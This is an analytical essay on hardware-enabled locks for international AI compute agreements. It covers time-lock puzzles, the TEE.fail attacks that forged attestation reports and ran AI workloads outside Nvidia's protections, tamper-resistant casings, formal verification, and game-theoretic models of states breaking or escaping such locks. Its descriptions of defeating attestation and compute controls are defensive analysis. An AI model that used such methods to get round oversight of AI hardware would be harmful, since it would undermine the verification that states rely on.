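In 1999, the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT sealed a time capsule that was to stay shut for 35 years, or until someone solved a puzzle by the cryptographer Ron Rivest. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, sets out how it worked. The solver had to compute

2^(2^t) (mod n)

where n is the product of two large secret primes. In practice this means starting with 2, squaring it, dividing by n, keeping the remainder, squaring that, and repeating the process t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no quicker than one. Rivest knew the two primes, which gave him a short cut to the answer.

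To make the puzzle last, Rivest had to guess how fast a single chain of calculations would run over the next 35 years. He explained in a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, that he started from 3,000 squarings a second, his estimate for a Java program in 1999. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22 per cent a year until 2012 and 7.5 per cent a year after that, so he set t, the number of squarings, at about 80 trillion.

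Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, finished the calculation in April 2019, after running his software for three years and three months. Less than a month later, a team using chips that engineers can rewire for a particular task finished it after only two months of work.

Rivest said his forecast had been within a factor of two, which is fair if one compares 20 years with 35, but it was much further out on speed. Fabrot must have averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, some 14 times the forecast for those years and four times the forecast for 2034. The team with special chips averaged about 15 million, more than 200 times the forecast for the time. Better code probably explains part of Fabrot's lead, since the starting figure came from a Java program. Neither solver found a mathematical shortcut; both did the squarings faster than Rivest had thought possible.

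The puzzle may also have lasted so long because hardly anyone was trying to solve it. Rivest was surprised by the solution and had no idea anyone was working on it. A box of mementoes attracts few attackers, so 20 years of survival is weak evidence about a lock that stands between a state and world dominance. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019) announced a successor that should take at least 15 years to solve, which again makes 2034 the target date.

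Both of these locks had a great advantage over a tamper-proof casing because anyone could count the steps needed to break them. People argued about how fast and how cheaply a machine could take those steps. The steps needed to open a casing depend on which method the attacker thinks of, so nobody can count them.

### When the attacker owns the chip

Confidential computing is the closest thing to a flexHEG already in wide use. In server processors from Intel and AMD, it relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas whose contents should stay hidden even from someone who controls the rest of the machine's software.

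Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated these protections on current server processors from both companies. They needed physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The cost fell because the researchers found a cheaper method, which no forecast based on chip speed would have predicted.

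Researchers extracted a secret key from an Intel machine that still counted as fully trusted and up to date, so they could sign false reports in the machine's name about what it was running. They also ran AI workloads without any of the protections of Nvidia's confidential computing system, while still passing its checks. A leading state that could do the same to a flexHEG would have chips that appeared to obey an agreement while breaking it.

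AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no fix because its product is not supposed to withstand physical attacks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that Intel also considers such attacks outside what its products must withstand. Intel told the researchers that it could not change the relevant part of its existing processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise says that a repair requires different hardware.

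The weakness came from a commercial compromise. Chuang and colleagues explain that an earlier Intel design for personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some of that protection so that the server version could cover up to a terabyte.

Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws they have no obligation to fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needed physical access and fell outside the company's promises, but AMD still released fixes in December 2025. It could do so because this flaw was in firmware, the built-in software that a manufacturer can replace after a chip has left the factory.

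Cloud customers have another defence, because an attacker needs physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that this makes servers in closely guarded data centres safer, and some users now check that a chip is in such a place before they trust it. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers behind a related attack in 2025 saw rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and people who could tamper with memory parts during manufacture or shipping as the likely attackers. These are exceptional dangers for a company renting a server, but the leader employs the technicians and guards in its own data centres, so it could get physical access to the machines.

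The owner of a chip also has unlimited time to attack it. A thief in a data centre gets a few minutes and one attempt, while a state can take a thousand chips to a laboratory, ruin them all and order a thousand more. Suppose a tamper response destroys the chip in 999 out of 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent. After 3,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95 per cent. A leading AI state could easily spare 3,000 chips. One success would free only one chip, but the laboratory might learn from it how to open the next one more reliably.

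None of this proves that a flexHEG would fail. The products that Chuang and colleagues attacked have no tamper-responsive casing. Petrie and colleagues describe a flexHEG design that keeps the chip's memory inside such a casing, so an attacker would have to get through it before trying a similar attack. The designers also intend a flexHEG to withstand attacks by states, a level of protection that Intel and AMD do not claim for their products.

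Aarne and Petrie had expected ordinary commercial security to fall short. They argue that chip companies rush new products to market with too little security testing, and that most buyers cannot easily judge how secure the chips are. They think unhurried, open expert review could produce much more secure chips. That seems likely, but the episode is still a warning about relying on estimates of what an attack would cost.

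### How much sooner would a lock fail?

AI could bring forward the end of a lock by speeding up progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose that breaking a lock takes M times the ability that attackers have today, and that their ability doubles every T years. The lock then lasts

T × log₂ M

years. A lock with a thousandfold margin lasts about 20 years if attackers' ability doubles every two years. If it doubles every six months, the same lock lasts five.

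To get the 20 years back, the designer would need a margin of about a trillion. A cipher can provide this with only 30 more bits of key. Diffie and Hellman wanted keys of 128 to 256 bits in 1976, and even a 128-bit key would have had 72 more bits than DES's, each doubling the work of trying every key. A modern cipher with a long key could therefore survive an enormous acceleration in computing. The designer of a casing can't add strength by a known amount, because nobody knows whether another layer would double the attacker's work or only add a little to it.

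The formula also assumes that attackers improve smoothly, but the discovery of a flaw can eliminate the whole margin within hours. Finding flaws is probably the more important way AI threatens locks. An AI system could break a guarantee processor by finding a software mistake that the designers missed, even if computing power grows no faster than they forecast.

Tests of AI systems as hackers are only partly relevant to this danger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI systems on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. A system that does well there may be good at finding and combining software flaws, and a guarantee processor runs software too. But these networks differ from a tamper-protected chip that several states have examined, and breaking into them takes no laboratory work. Good results on a range should therefore make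 a rival more worried about the lock's software, though they give it much less reason to change its mind about the casing.

Physical attacks will probably speed up less than software attacks. An AI can run software millions of times, but somebody still has to prepare each chip, take the measurements and replace the chip when the experiment destroys it. AI could suggest better experiments and learn more from each one. It could also find cheaper equipment that does the same job, as Chuang and colleagues did.

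### What a proof can cover

Lock designers will have AI too, and can use it to look for flaws before the first chip leaves the factory, when fixing them requires only a change to the design. They can also use it to compare every detail of a design with the reason given for it. Aarne and Petrie want participating states to justify each design choice to one another, so that a feature with no good explanation stands out. They would also let independent researchers obtain randomly selected devices and try old and new attacks on them, so the search for flaws could continue after installation.

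The most ambitious use of AI would be in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does what its specification says. A proof covers every case the specification describes, including those attackers haven't thought of yet, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. If AI made such proofs much easier to write, designers could remove whole classes of software flaw instead of trying to find each flaw before attackers do.

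Aarne and Petrie think that the guarantee processor's software, firmware and logical design are well suited to this. They point to open-source projects that could serve as models or even components, such as OpenTitan, a design for security chips, and seL4, a small operating-system core. They are much less hopeful about the enclosure, because designing physical defences is a less established science.

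It is easier to prove something about a program than about a physical casing because a program has exact rules, and a computer can check each step of an argument about them. To prove something about a casing, engineers would first have to describe every way a person could interfere with it, including ways nobody has invented. The proof would be only as reliable as that description, which would be a guess about physics and human ingenuity.

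Proofs about software rest on similar assumptions about how the hardware behaves. Verifying the program inside one of the processors that Chuang and colleagues attacked would have given little protection, because their method relied on the hardware revealing more than programmers had assumed, not on a mistake in the program. Better proofs are therefore likely to make attackers target the casing instead of the software. That would still help the rival, because an attacker has to open casings one at a time.

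### The lock stays the same while the attacker improves

A lock's builders review it with the best tools available at the time, but attackers later have better ones. Updates can partly solve this problem for software. If a defender's AI finds a flaw in the guarantee processor's firmware, an update can fix it, and the flexHEG design already calls for regular updates. Whether the fix arrives in time depends on who finds the flaw first and whether they report it.

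An update can't strengthen a chip's casing, so the casing must hold for as long as the chip matters. The estimate cited earlier suggests that a locked chip stays useful at the frontier for roughly three or four years. If attackers' ability doubled every six months, they would be 64 to 256 times as able by the end of that period as when the casing was designed. Building a casing to withstand them would be hard, but much easier than building one to last forever, and new casings could use whatever defenders had learned in the meantime. A lock that protected a finished AI model would need to last longer, because an attacker could keep an old chip and open it once the tools were good enough.

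DES shows that a lock can stay in place after its expected life is over. Its builders had good reasons to replace it and no opponent who could stop them, but replacing it took decades. States that depended on a lock would also have to agree on the new design, and by then the leader might have less reason to want a new lock.

### Flaws that only one side can see

If the rival's AI is weaker than the leader's, the rival may also miss a flaw that the leader finds, even when both states have complete access to the lock's design. The leader could then sign the agreement and install the lock without disclosing the flaw.

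A similar gap in knowledge existed when the Bureau adopted DES. The NSA helped evaluate IBM's cipher and recommended changes to its S-boxes, the tables that do much of the scrambling. According to Branstad and colleagues, the designer told the September workshop that some of his criteria coincided with classified ones and that he had agreed not to publish them. He also said that 17 man-years of analysis had found no shortcut for breaking the cipher. One participant had studied the tables independently and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door. Most of the others accepted the designer's assurance that the choices made the cipher stronger.

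The assurance turned out to be true. NIST says the changes strengthened DES against several attacks that were not public in 1977. Aarne and Petrie mention a long-standing suspicion that the NSA had deliberately weakened the cipher, but NIST's account suggests the opposite about the tables. Still, the doubters had no good way of knowing this at the time, because outsiders would have seen much the same thing whether the agency that understood the cipher best had used its knowledge to strengthen the tables or to sabotage them. Public researchers needed years to catch up, and a rival that feared a sudden shift in power might not have that long.

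NIST draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Many ciphers with secret designs turned out to be insecure after people had started using them, while DES earned trust because so many researchers tried to break it. A published flexHEG design would benefit in the same way. But public review works best when at least some reviewers are as skilled as the attacker, and a state far ahead in AI might be more skilled than all of them.

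Formal proofs could narrow this gap, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Similarly, EFF's machine took days to find a DES key, but anyone could confirm the key by encrypting a message. The leader's AI could write a proof that the guarantee processor's software follows its specification, and the rival could check it with a simple program of its own, without needing to trust the leader's AI or have one as capable.

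The rival would still have to judge whether the specification forbade everything it feared, and whether the physical chip behaved as the proof assumed. The leader's AI might notice a gap in the specification or in the proof's assumptions that the rival's AI could not. The rival would have no proof to check for the casing. It could only try to open samples itself and hope that, if it failed, the leader would fail too.

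## Does a lock only move the commitment problem up one level?

If the leader might one day be able to defeat its own lock, the rival has to trust it not to. The lock then seems to have gained nothing. The rival could not believe the leader's promise not to use its power, and it has no better reason to believe a promise not to break the lock. This argument has four premises:

1. The rival fears what the leader will do with its future power.
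2. A lock removes that fear only if it binds the future leader.
3. The future leader may be able to defeat the lock.
4. The leader cannot credibly promise now that it won't.

The conclusion is that the rival has as much reason to attack as it had before.

The conclusion does not quite follow. All four premises could be true of a lock with a 1 per cent chance of failing, and such a lock would leave the rival far safer. The argument needs a stronger premise 3, that the future leader will almost certainly be able to defeat the lock. The current premises show only that some of the original problem survives, so we still need to ask how much.

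### An unreliable lock can be good enough

In the earlier numerical case, two states divide a stake of 100. The rival gets 35 by attacking now, or 10 by waiting until the leader's odds of victory reach 90 per cent. Suppose a lock keeps the odds even for as long as it holds. The rival then gets 50 if the lock holds and 10 if it fails. If the holding probability is h, waiting is at least as good as attacking when

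50h + 10(1 − h) ≥ 35

which means that h must be at least 0.625. A lock that fails three times in eight can still prevent the war. Premise 3 may therefore be true and do little harm.

The threshold depends on how much the rival would lose by fighting. Patell and Guest derive a general rule that the rival waits as long as the chance of domination is no more than c/V_B, where c is the rival's loss from war and V_B is its loss from domination. Measured against an even split, those losses are 15 and 40, which gives the same limit of 37.5 per cent. If the rival's loss from war were 30, it would accept a 75 per cent chance of domination. An unreliable lock may therefore be enough between nuclear powers, whose losses in a war could be enormous.

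Patell and Guest apply their rule to the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, not to the chance that a lock fails. But the rival suffers only if the leader can escape the lock and chooses to exploit its power. If each had a 60 per cent chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 36 per cent, just inside the limit. Doubts about whether the leader would exploit its power weaken premise 1 and make a mediocre lock more useful. The two are probably not independent, though, because a leader that wants to exploit its power will work harder to defeat the lock. Even a leader with no hostile aims might use its stronger position to drive a harder bargain.

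### When the lock is expected to weaken

If a lock has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, the probability that it still holds stays above 0.625 for 23 years. But the leader's AI keeps improving, so the annual risk will probably rise. If that risk starts at 2 per cent and doubles every year, the probability stays above 0.625 for only four years, and by the end of the fifth the lock has probably failed.

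The rival can reconsider every year, so these figures do not determine when it would attack. In the version of the case where the stake yields 10 a year and both states value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, an even split gives the rival 5 a year. Waiting one more year postpones a war in which it would lose 15, and that delay is worth 1.5 to it. But if the lock fails during that year, the rival faces a future worth 10 when it could have had 35 by fighting. That loss of 25 is worth 22.5 today. So the rival waits only if the chance of failure in the coming year is below 1.5/22.5, or about 6.7 per cent.

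With a constant risk of 2 per cent, the rival would never attack, even though the lock would almost certainly fail eventually. With a doubling risk, it would attack at the start of the third year, when the lock still had a 94 per cent chance of being intact. The leader could delay this by giving the rival a larger share of each year's income:

| Year | Chance of failure during the year | Chance that the lock is intact at the end | Income the rival needs to keep waiting |
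|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4% | 94% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 8% | 87% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 16% | 73% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 32% | 49% | 10.7 |

Even the fifth year's entire income of 10 would not be enough. Compensation therefore extends the peace by two years. The rival then attacks while the lock is still working, because it expects the lock to fail soon and cannot risk waiting to find out exactly when.

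The attack could come even earlier. If the leader expects the rival to attack at the start of the fifth year, it has a reason to strike first in the fourth, and the rival then has a reason to strike in the third. Powell traces preventive wars and wars over the advantage of striking first to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that waits lets its opponent strike first. How much earlier the war starts depends on how large the advantage of striking first is, and on whether the two states expect the lock to weaken at the same time.

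A leader could avoid the problem by replacing the lock before the risk gets too high. If it replaced the lock every two years, and each new lock started at 2 per cent, the yearly risk would alternate between 2 and 4 per cent and never reach the level that provokes an attack. But the leader would have to keep choosing to replace the lock, which brings back the succession problem. A lock that weakens over time is also less of a problem if the rival expects to catch up before it becomes weak.

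### Locks that punish

An escrow or an automatic penalty leaves the leader free to attack but makes it lose something if it does. This challenges premise 2, because such a lock can work without binding the future leader, as long as the loss outweighs what the leader would gain from domination.

Patell and Guest examine the idea with a simple game. The leader is privately either restrained or aggressive. It begins by accepting a penalty m, which it will suffer if it ever exploits a decisive strategic advantage. The rival sees the penalty and decides whether to attack, at a cost of c to each side. If it does not attack, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Domination is worth V_D to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Both kinds of leader accept the penalty and leave the rival alone if

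m ≥ V_D

so the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination. If the two states are splitting the stake evenly, domination would raise the leader's share from 50 to 90, and the penalty must be at least 40. (The figure was 30 in the earlier case because the leader was already keeping 60.)

A smaller penalty would not even show good intentions. An aggressive leader would agree to it, just as it would make an expensive gesture, to get safely through the dangerous period, and could then incur the penalty and dominate the rival. The rival is therefore safe only if the penalty would deter the most aggressive leader it has reason to fear.

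Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader might hate leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival could later build powerful AI of its own. If it would rather fight now than leave the advantage unused, a large enough penalty will make it refuse, which will reveal that it is aggressive. If war costs 15, the penalty must be at least 55, and leaving the advantage unused must cost the leader at least 15. But the rival responds to the refusal by attacking, so the penalty would separate the two kinds of leader only by starting a war with the aggressive one.

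Growth makes the condition harder to meet, because it can raise the gain from domination while the leader gets better at escaping the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 80, and the leader's gain from domination starts at 40 and grows by 20 per cent a year. The gain is about 69 after three years, still below the penalty, but about 83 after four. If the leader's chance of suffering the penalty also starts at 100 per cent and falls by ten percentage points a year, the expected penalty after three years is 56, which is already less than the gain and so too low to deter the leader.

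Growth does not always have this effect. Some penalties would grow with the leader's economy, and a leader that becomes ten times as rich may not care ten times as much about taking the rival's share. But if the penalty does become too small to deter the leader, anyone with a forecast of the leader's growth can estimate when that will happen, which encourages the rival to attack before then.

### Proving that a lock cannot be broken

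So far the rival has known the chance that the lock will fail. In practice it has to estimate that chance, and the leader may know much more. Suppose the leader has built a lock that it cannot break. It can tell the rival so, but a leader that had found a flaw would make the same claim. The leader can share the lock's design, but it cannot prove that it knows of no flaw. If the rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader has found a way out, it will attack, even though the leader cannot break the lock.

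Inspection can help. Imagine that the rival starts with these even odds and then reviews the lock. If a flaw exists, the review has a probability d of finding it. After a clean review, the chance that the leader has a way out falls to

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

This is below the limit of 37.5 per cent only if d is greater than 0.4, meaning that the review would find more than four flaws in ten. If the leader's AI pulled so far ahead that the rival's review would find only two in ten, a clean result would still leave a 44 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and the rival would attack.

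Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers a similar problem between advanced AI systems. Leskelä defines the ability to commit as the ability to make others expect what you actually intend to do. Showing its code to another AI may not be enough to give an AI this ability. A more capable system could hide its intentions from a less capable one, and even a fully transparent system might have secretly changed something in its surroundings before anyone inspected it. Similarly, a state could secretly build an unlocked data centre before inviting inspectors in.

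Leskelä suggests that several systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, solely to check their commitments. It would have to keep growing as they grew. Leskelä expects it to be expensive, though perhaps necessary only during an unstable early period. Between states, a more basic obstacle is that an arbitrator able to check the leader's AI would have to be more capable than that AI, and whoever controlled it might gain the advantage that the rival fears.

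*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes a result by Monteiro and Alexandre Debs about states that choose to invest in military power. If everybody can see the investment, a state avoids making a large one because it would provoke an attack, and peace holds. Preventive war requires uncertainty about whether the state has invested. A project to defeat the lock would be an investment of this kind. If the rival could see it, premise 4 would matter much less, because fear of an attack would restrain the leader even if its promise did not.

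But the leader might never need such a project. An AI it built for medicine or software might also be able to find the flaw. The rival could watch every weapons laboratory in the leader's country and still not know whether the leader had gained a way to disable the safeguards, and the leader itself might not know until it checked.

### Who enforces the promise not to break the lock?

Premise 4 is a version of an old puzzle. A promise needs an enforcer, and someone must then make sure the enforcer does its job. The economist Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes the question from the Roman author Juvenal, who doubted that men could keep their wives faithful by posting guards, because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards would need a third to watch them, and so on without end.

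The same puzzle applies to ordinary laws. In *Why are some laws ineffective and how do we make them work*, Kaushik Basu asks why "ink on paper" about a speed limit should make drivers slow down. They slow down because a traffic warden may fine them, but the warden is only a person reading the same paper. In a comment reproduced in *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?*, the economist Herb Gintis says that the officer issues tickets because his captain would otherwise punish him, that the captain must have a similar reason to punish him, and so on.

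Since people do mostly obey speed limits, the chain of enforcers must end somewhere. Basu argues that a law works by changing what people expect of one another. The Pioneer's review of his book, *The Republic of Beliefs*, quotes him on the need to treat the police and the judge as players in the same game as everyone else. If everyone expects everyone else to act on the law, each person has a reason to act on it too, and no final enforcer is needed. Myerson's *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009) likewise revises Hurwicz's theory to allow for such shared expectations.

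Hurwicz offers several other ways to stop the regress. Some officials are honest and have the standing to discipline the rest. Voters can remove a corrupt supervisor, although the officials also police the voters. Three guards can watch one another in a circle, so nobody goes unwatched. Self-interest can also stop the regress. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials exposed them in a sting that advanced the officials' own careers.

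Hurwicz also mentions devices that need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. His other example is a custom of some tribes in Washington state, who punished people by leaving them on an island without a boat, too far from the shore to swim. Locks belong in this group, which he calls "perhaps least important". They appeal to states because a physical barrier seems to end the regress without adding another official. But the island holds a prisoner only while he cannot swim that far, and the leading state expects to become much better at defeating its own locks.

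Hurwicz's distinction between the rules and the "true game" explains why a lock alone does not solve the commitment problem. The true game includes every move a player could make, legal or not, and enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. A lock makes one illegal move harder, but trying to defeat the lock is another illegal move, so something has to make that unattractive too.

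Political history gives some reason to think that a ruler can bind himself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) cites a 1989 study of seventeenth-century England by Douglass North and Barry Weingast as arguing that a transfer of political power, for instance to a representative parliament, can solve a commitment problem within a state. The transfer works because it gives the weaker side a say later, when the ruler might want to break the deal. A king could in principle discard a constitution too, so if the regress argument proved that no ruler could ever bind himself, it would also wrongly imply that constitutions can never bind kings.

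These replies show that premise 4 does not always hold, but they all depend on enforcers who remain strong enough to restrain whoever is bound. Parliament can restrain a king who depends on it for taxes, and voters can restrain an official who cannot ignore the election. A circle of guards works until one of them can overpower the others, and a decisive strategic advantage would put the leader in that position. If other states all expected one another to cut off trade with a leader that tampered with its locks, that expectation could deter the leader while it still needed the trade. The regress is therefore a much greater threat to a commitment that must survive total dominance than to one that must survive a large but incomplete lead.

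### Giving up power instead of promising not to use it

Chadefaux asks why a rising state does not give away some of its future strength. In most models of preventive war, states bargain over territory or wealth while their power shifts on its own. In his model, they also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war, and he proves that this always leads to peace, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

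In the numerical case, the rival attacks only if it expects the leader's odds to pass 65 per cent. A leader that gave up enough strength to hold its odds at 65 per cent could keep 65, instead of ending up with 35 after a war. It would not have to promise anything about how it would use its remaining strength. This avoids premise 2, because the future leader is weaker but still free to do whatever it likes.

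States have made such bargains. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, France and Italy, led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could issue fines but had no physical means of enforcing them. Chadefaux argues that the arrangement gave early warning of rearmament while still letting Germany's economy grow. It wasn't the only reason for the peace that followed, since West Germany also hosted American and British troops. Chadefaux also notes that the arms control deals of the 1930s either never materialised or failed to prevent Germany's rise.

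He also lists several reasons why the bargain may fail, and most of them apply to AI. States cannot hand over knowledge and experience. Chadefaux thinks this is less serious than it sounds, because know-how wins wars only in combination with material things, which a state can give up. He suggests that power might take the form

MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ

where M stands for material strength and I for immaterial strength such as knowledge. A state can then offset any rise in I by reducing M. But the size of the sacrifice depends heavily on a. If the two count equally (a = ½) and the leader's know-how quadruples, it must give up three-quarters of its material strength to stay where it was. If know-how counts for more (a = ¼), it must give up 63 parts in 64. An AI leader whose advantage lay mainly in better algorithms might have to scrap nearly all its chips, and then scrap most of the remainder after the next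 breakthrough.

Some kinds of power also come all at once, as in Chadefaux's example of a state's first nuclear weapon. If a single advance brought a decisive strategic advantage, the leader might have to choose between a concession too small to reassure the rival and one so large that the leader would fear the rival instead.

Growth creates another difficulty, because the resources that make a country richer also make it stronger. A state can scrap its warships and still outgrow its neighbours, and it may refuse to slow its economy to reassure them. In this version of the model, Chadefaux finds that war can occur if the two sides value the future differently. A rising state that cares mostly about the present will not concede enough now to satisfy a declining state that worries about the future.

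Concessions to one rival also weaken the leader against everybody else. If the United States gave up computing power to reassure China, it would have less to use against Russia. A new government might also abandon the schedule of concessions its predecessor agreed to.

A lock is somewhere between a promise and a real transfer of power. Chadefaux's proof assumes that whatever the leader gives up stays given up in the next period. A leader that scrapped a battleship would have to build another to replace it, but a leader that locked a chip might find a way to unlock it. Locks that destroy the chip when somebody tampers with them, or that leave essential parts of the chip with another state, are closer to a real concession than locks that only block commands.

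### When the second problem is as large as the first

Without a lock, the rival loses 40 by waiting, compared with an even split. With a lock, its expected loss is 40 multiplied by the chance that the lock fails. So the second commitment problem is as large as the first only if the lock is certain to fail. But a smaller problem can still cause a war. If the lock has an even chance of holding, the rival's expected loss from waiting falls to 20, and it still attacks because it would lose only 15 in a war.

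The relevant chance of failure is the chance that the lock fails if the leader pulls far ahead. Suppose the leader's AI has a 30 per cent chance of taking off within ten years, and the lock has an 80 per cent chance of still being intact by then. If all the failures happen in the futures in which the AI takes off, the lock will fail in two-thirds of the cases in which anybody needs it. A rival that accepted the 30 per cent figure would put the overall chance of domination at 20 per cent and wait, while a rival that was certain of the take-off would attack.

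The two problems are therefore closest in size when the same advance gives the leader both its dominance and a way to escape the lock. A software flaw is the clearest case, since an AI good enough at hacking to cripple the rival's defences might also be able to unlock every chip at once. A fixed penalty has a similar weakness, because the growth that makes domination more valuable also makes the penalty easier to bear. If the leader can release the lock with its own signature, it needs no such advance, and the lock adds almost nothing to the original promise.

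The second problem is much smaller when defeating the lock takes slow physical work that better AI does little to speed up, or when other states hold something the leader still needs. It is also smaller if the rival doubts the take-off will happen, or expects to catch up before the lock weakens. In these conditions, the rival can be right to wait even if the leader could eventually break the lock.

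## Is it safer to detect a broken lock than to rely on its holding?

So far the rival has had to rely on the lock holding, and it learned of a failure only after the leader could take what it wanted. It would be better off learning of a break while it could still respond. A flexHEG can report a computation as well as block it, and Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement built on each ability. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations. In a verification agreement, the chips only report, and states respond to violations by other means, probably including dropping the limits themselves.

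Aarne and Petrie think that verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset, even though a state can leave a verification agreement whenever it likes.

### What would a state gain by cheating first?

They compare the two with a simple model. Two states have an agreement, and each can keep to it or secretly break it to get ahead. Once the other side notices, both race until one of them wins or the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning the race is worth W. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe and q is the chance that the first state to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe, neither state gains by cheating as long as

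W(1 − p)q < 1

Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, so the agreement holds while q is below 0.74. A state would need odds of almost three to one for cheating to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think a verification system could catch cheating quickly enough to make such odds very unlikely.

Both inputs are rough. A state that valued land and resources in proportion to their amount would put W, the value of winning, between 2 and 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. The 10 per cent draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because they consider a race without any coordination. The result is most sensitive to W. If W is 2 instead of 1.5, q has to stay below 0.56, which allows hardly any advantage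 from moving first.

They also claim that the agreement is stable whatever the value of q if p is greater than 1/W. This does not follow from their own condition. The worst case is a cheat that is sure to win any race that avoids catastrophe, so q is 1 and the condition becomes

p > 1 − 1/W

When W, the value of winning, is 1.5, the correct threshold for the chance of catastrophe is 33 per cent, but the paper's rule gives 67, which makes the agreement look more fragile than it is. The two formulas give the same threshold when W is 2. Above that, the mistake becomes dangerous because it makes the agreement look safer than it is. When W is 4, the agreement counts as safe under the paper's rule once the chance of catastrophe passes 25 per cent, but the correct threshold is 75. The 0.74 result does not depend on this rule.

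The limit on q depends more on the assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather lose to other people than have AI destroy it. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit drops from 0.74 to 0.68.

### A leader that keeps pulling ahead

The model assumes the two sides are equal, so if the victim notices the cheating at once, the race restarts roughly level and q is close to 0.5. But a leading state would still have the lead it held before it cheated, even if detection cancelled the head start it gained by cheating. If it would win an open race four times in five, q is 0.8 even with instant detection. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.08 to the leader, more than the 1 it gets by staying.

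Aarne and Petrie consider unequal sides only when they ask whether states would join. They say that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values for the other variables. With W at 1.5, this holds if the chance of catastrophe is above 17 per cent, but not at the 10 per cent in their main example. They also suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement would have to be worth 1.08 to a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and 1.28 to one with a 95 per cent chance. An agreement that froze the balance of power would stop the value the leader requires from rising. One that only ruled out certain uses of AI would let the leader's advantage grow even if the leader kept every rule, and the rival would probably have less to offer each time that value rose.

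Aarne and Petrie point out that a state almost certain to win the race could also give up some of its lead to lower the risk of catastrophe. For example, a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning and a one-in-three chance of catastrophe stays in the agreement, because breaking it is worth only 0.95. But if slowing down would cut the risk to one in five and its chance of winning to 90 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.08, so it leaves. The fear of disaster may therefore restrain two evenly matched states much better than it restrains a state far enough ahead to slow down.

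### One side free, the other still locked

Aarne and Petrie argue for verification by considering what happens when a ruleset fails. Suppose the leader finds a software flaw and secretly unlocks its own chips. The rival's chips stay locked. Even if the rival discovers this, it must find its own way to unlock them, and until it does, only the leader is racing. Under a verification agreement, the rival's chips are never locked, so it can drop the limits as soon as it detects the cheating.

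In the model, this difference affects q, the chance that the first state to cheat wins. If q is 55 per cent under verification and 85 per cent after a state secretly breaks a ruleset, cheating is worth 0.74 in the first case and 1.15 in the second. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows how long a state would need to unlock its own chips.

The leader could then use the rules against the rival. If any change to the rules needs the leader's signature, the leader can veto a change that would release the rival's chips. Unless the states had let a smaller group extend the old rules, the leader could also refuse to sign the regular updates that the chips need, which would shut down the rival's chips while the leader's own kept running. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a disaster could make ruleset agreements unacceptable to many important states.

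The danger is greatest if a single flaw unlocks a whole fleet of chips at once. It is smaller if the leader has to unlock them one at a time, because its advantage then grows slowly and the rival has longer to notice.

Verification has a serious weakness of its own. Both states keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, and if the agreement collapses they can switch all of them to forbidden work immediately. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang. A working ruleset unravels more slowly. A state that makes its own chips can leave by producing unlocked ones, but this takes time, which gives other states a chance to react. Oddly, the danger of a sudden race favours verification in the model, since a higher chance of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. Raising that chance from 10 to 30 per cent moves the limit on q from 0.74 to 0.95. Such an agreement might break down less often,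 but a breakdown would be more likely to end in disaster.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* for chips that block violations. They reason that a violation could do so much harm that no later penalty would matter, so an agreement has to prevent cheating, not just deter it. Ammann also worked on the flexHEG reports, so people close to the same project disagree about this.

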